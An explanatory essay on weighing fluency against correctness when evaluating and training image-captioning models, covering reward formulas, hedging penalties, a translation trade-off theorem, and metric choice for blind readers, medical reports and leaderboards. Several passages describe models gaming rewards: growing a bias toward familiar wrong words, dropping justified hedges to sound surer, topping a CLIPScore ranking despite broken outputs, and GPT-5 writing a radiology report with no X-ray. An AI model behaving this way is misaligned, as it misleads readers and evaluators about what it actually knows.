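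### Can a fluency reward make a model sound right?

Rewarding good wording carries the opposite risk. In an idealised version of training with that penalty, the new probability of a text is

new p(text | image) ∝ old p(text | image) × e^(reward/η)

where η is the strength of the penalty. If the reward includes a fluency score *f*(text) that doesn't depend on the image, the logarithm of the new probability gains a term *f*(text)/η. This has the same effect as strengthening the language prior.

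For the photo of the otter, the model preferred "dog" to "otter" by 6 to 1 (the numbers in this example are invented). A reward for grammar alone would give both sentences the same score and leave the ratio unchanged. But a judge of fluency might score the more familiar "dog" sentence 0.1 higher for sounding natural. If η is 0.05, the preference for "dog" would then grow by a factor of e², to about 44 to 1. Adding a correctness reward that favoured "otter" by 0.2 would put "otter" slightly ahead. A fluency reward is therefore most dangerous when the judge of correctness misses the error.

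The way developers combine rewards can also magnify the effect of small differences in wording. BalCapRL compares several captions for the same image and divides each reward by its standard deviation across them before adding the rewards. Suppose three captions score 0.95 for language and a fourth scores 1.00, while for correctness three score 0.5 and one scores 0.9. After the division, a lead of 0.05 in language counts as much as a lead of 0.4 in correctness, unless the developers give language a smaller weight.

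There is little direct evidence from image descriptions. Ye and colleagues made deliberately biased versions of their own model by removing parts of the method, and report that training for pairwise preference can favour fluent but generic captions. RubiCap's results only partly support this. With the 3-billion-parameter model, its preference score rose by 4.5 while its score for correctness and completeness fell by 0.3, but with the 7-billion-parameter model both scores rose. These results concern vague captions more than false ones, and they don't isolate the effect of rewarding grammar.

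Penalties for hedging are a more specific concern. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) rewards captions for the accuracy of their claims, but multiplies the reward by

e^(−*c* × excess hedges)

where *c* sets how severe the penalty is. Captions of 150 to 300 words can contain one to three hedges before it applies. The aim is to stop a model from avoiding errors by making every claim vague. But a blurry photo may justify more than three expressions of doubt, and a model that learns to leave them out will sound surer than it should. The blind raters in the study by Huh and colleagues already found uncertain answers less believable, so training on their preferences could have a similar effect.

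### Accuracy and naturalness in translation

Research on translation suggests that accuracy and natural wording may conflict even without a badly designed reward. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) give the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The natural English translation, "My teacher is nice", leaves out the fact that the teacher is a woman, and including it produces the odd-sounding "My female teacher is nice".

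Their theory treats naturalness as a property of everything a system writes, not of single sentences. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could reliably tell its whole output from ordinary text in the target language. Let *A*(*N*) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach if its naturalness is at least *N*. They prove two things:

- *A*(*N*) never rises as *N* increases.
- If the measure of distance from ordinary text is convex (a common mathematical property), *A*(*N*) is concave, so each further step in naturalness costs at least as much accuracy as the last.

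The first result follows almost immediately, because a stricter requirement can only rule systems out. Neither result rules out a flat curve, on which text can become more natural without becoming less accurate. To argue that accuracy and naturalness really conflict, Flamich and colleagues add that what counts as natural English shouldn't depend on the language a text was translated from. The most accurate system's output would then match ordinary English only by an unlikely coincidence.

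They illustrated the curve by generating 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in a test set and choosing the best one for different weightings of accuracy and naturalness. The resulting curve fell and bent as predicted, but this method would produce such a curve whenever no single translation was best on both. Human ratings of competing translation systems are more informative. Among the weaker systems, those with better accuracy also had better fluency, but among the best systems this relationship reversed, most clearly for English to German and Japanese to Chinese.

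The mathematics doesn't require the source to be text, so it would also apply to images. But naturalness in this sense differs from fluency because it also depends on how common the content is. If a test set contains many photos of otters with frisbees, accurate captions won't resemble ordinary captions, however good the grammar. Comparing the captions with human captions of similar photos would reduce this problem, though Flamich and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for some cases where the reference text depends on the source.

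Completeness and fluency can also conflict, in a way closer to the conflict about the teacher. Kasai and colleagues quote a caption that describes a woman's bent knees, her towel, a striped umbrella, the sand and the sky in one overloaded sentence. Every detail makes the caption more complete, but few people would write it that way. A flawed sentence can still be improved in both respects, and the theorem doesn't imply that correcting "dog" to "otter" must make a caption less fluent.

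Flamich and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against naturalness instead of combining them. They expect scientific and legal texts to need more accuracy, and literary translation to benefit more from natural wording.

### Choosing by use

Berger and colleagues point out that what counts as a good caption depends on its purpose. A description for a blind reader usually has to replace the image, while a news caption adds to a picture that readers can see. For blind readers, it seems best to deduct substantial points for unclear wording, because they can't check the photo to find out whether the cloth is on the cat or on the table. Polished wording deserves no bonus, because it doesn't make the description more reliable. An honest warning that the photo is blurry shouldn't count as a fault.

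For medical reports, it is safer to report fluency separately and not calculate a total score. GPT-5 wrote a properly formatted radiology report without receiving an X-ray, so good presentation shouldn't compensate for a wrong finding. Some errors that look like slips of language belong under correctness, such as leaving "no" out of "no fracture", which reverses the meaning but is still grammatical.

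People who prepare captions as training data can discard bad examples, so they don't need to weigh fluency against accuracy. They can set a minimum standard for wording and then select for correctness and completeness. A missing hyphen does little harm, but a model trained on thousands of repetitive captions may learn to repeat itself. The filter should check for actual errors and repetition. If it rejects text just because a language model assigns it a low probability, it will also remove accurate captions of unusual scenes.

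Public leaderboards rank models, and developers are likely to train theirs to climb the ranking. If nearly all the entries are fluent, the ranking can be based on correctness and completeness, with fluency in a separate column. But a leaderboard based only on CLIPScore would have put the model with bad endings in 99.2% of its outputs first. A minimum fluency requirement would keep such a model out without giving the other entries extra points for style.

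Giving fluency a fixed weight in the overall judgement makes most sense when the texts differ widely in fluency, as they might when small models write in a language with little training data. That weight should depend on how much the errors bother readers of that language, since a weight chosen for nearly perfect English captions would be a poor guide.
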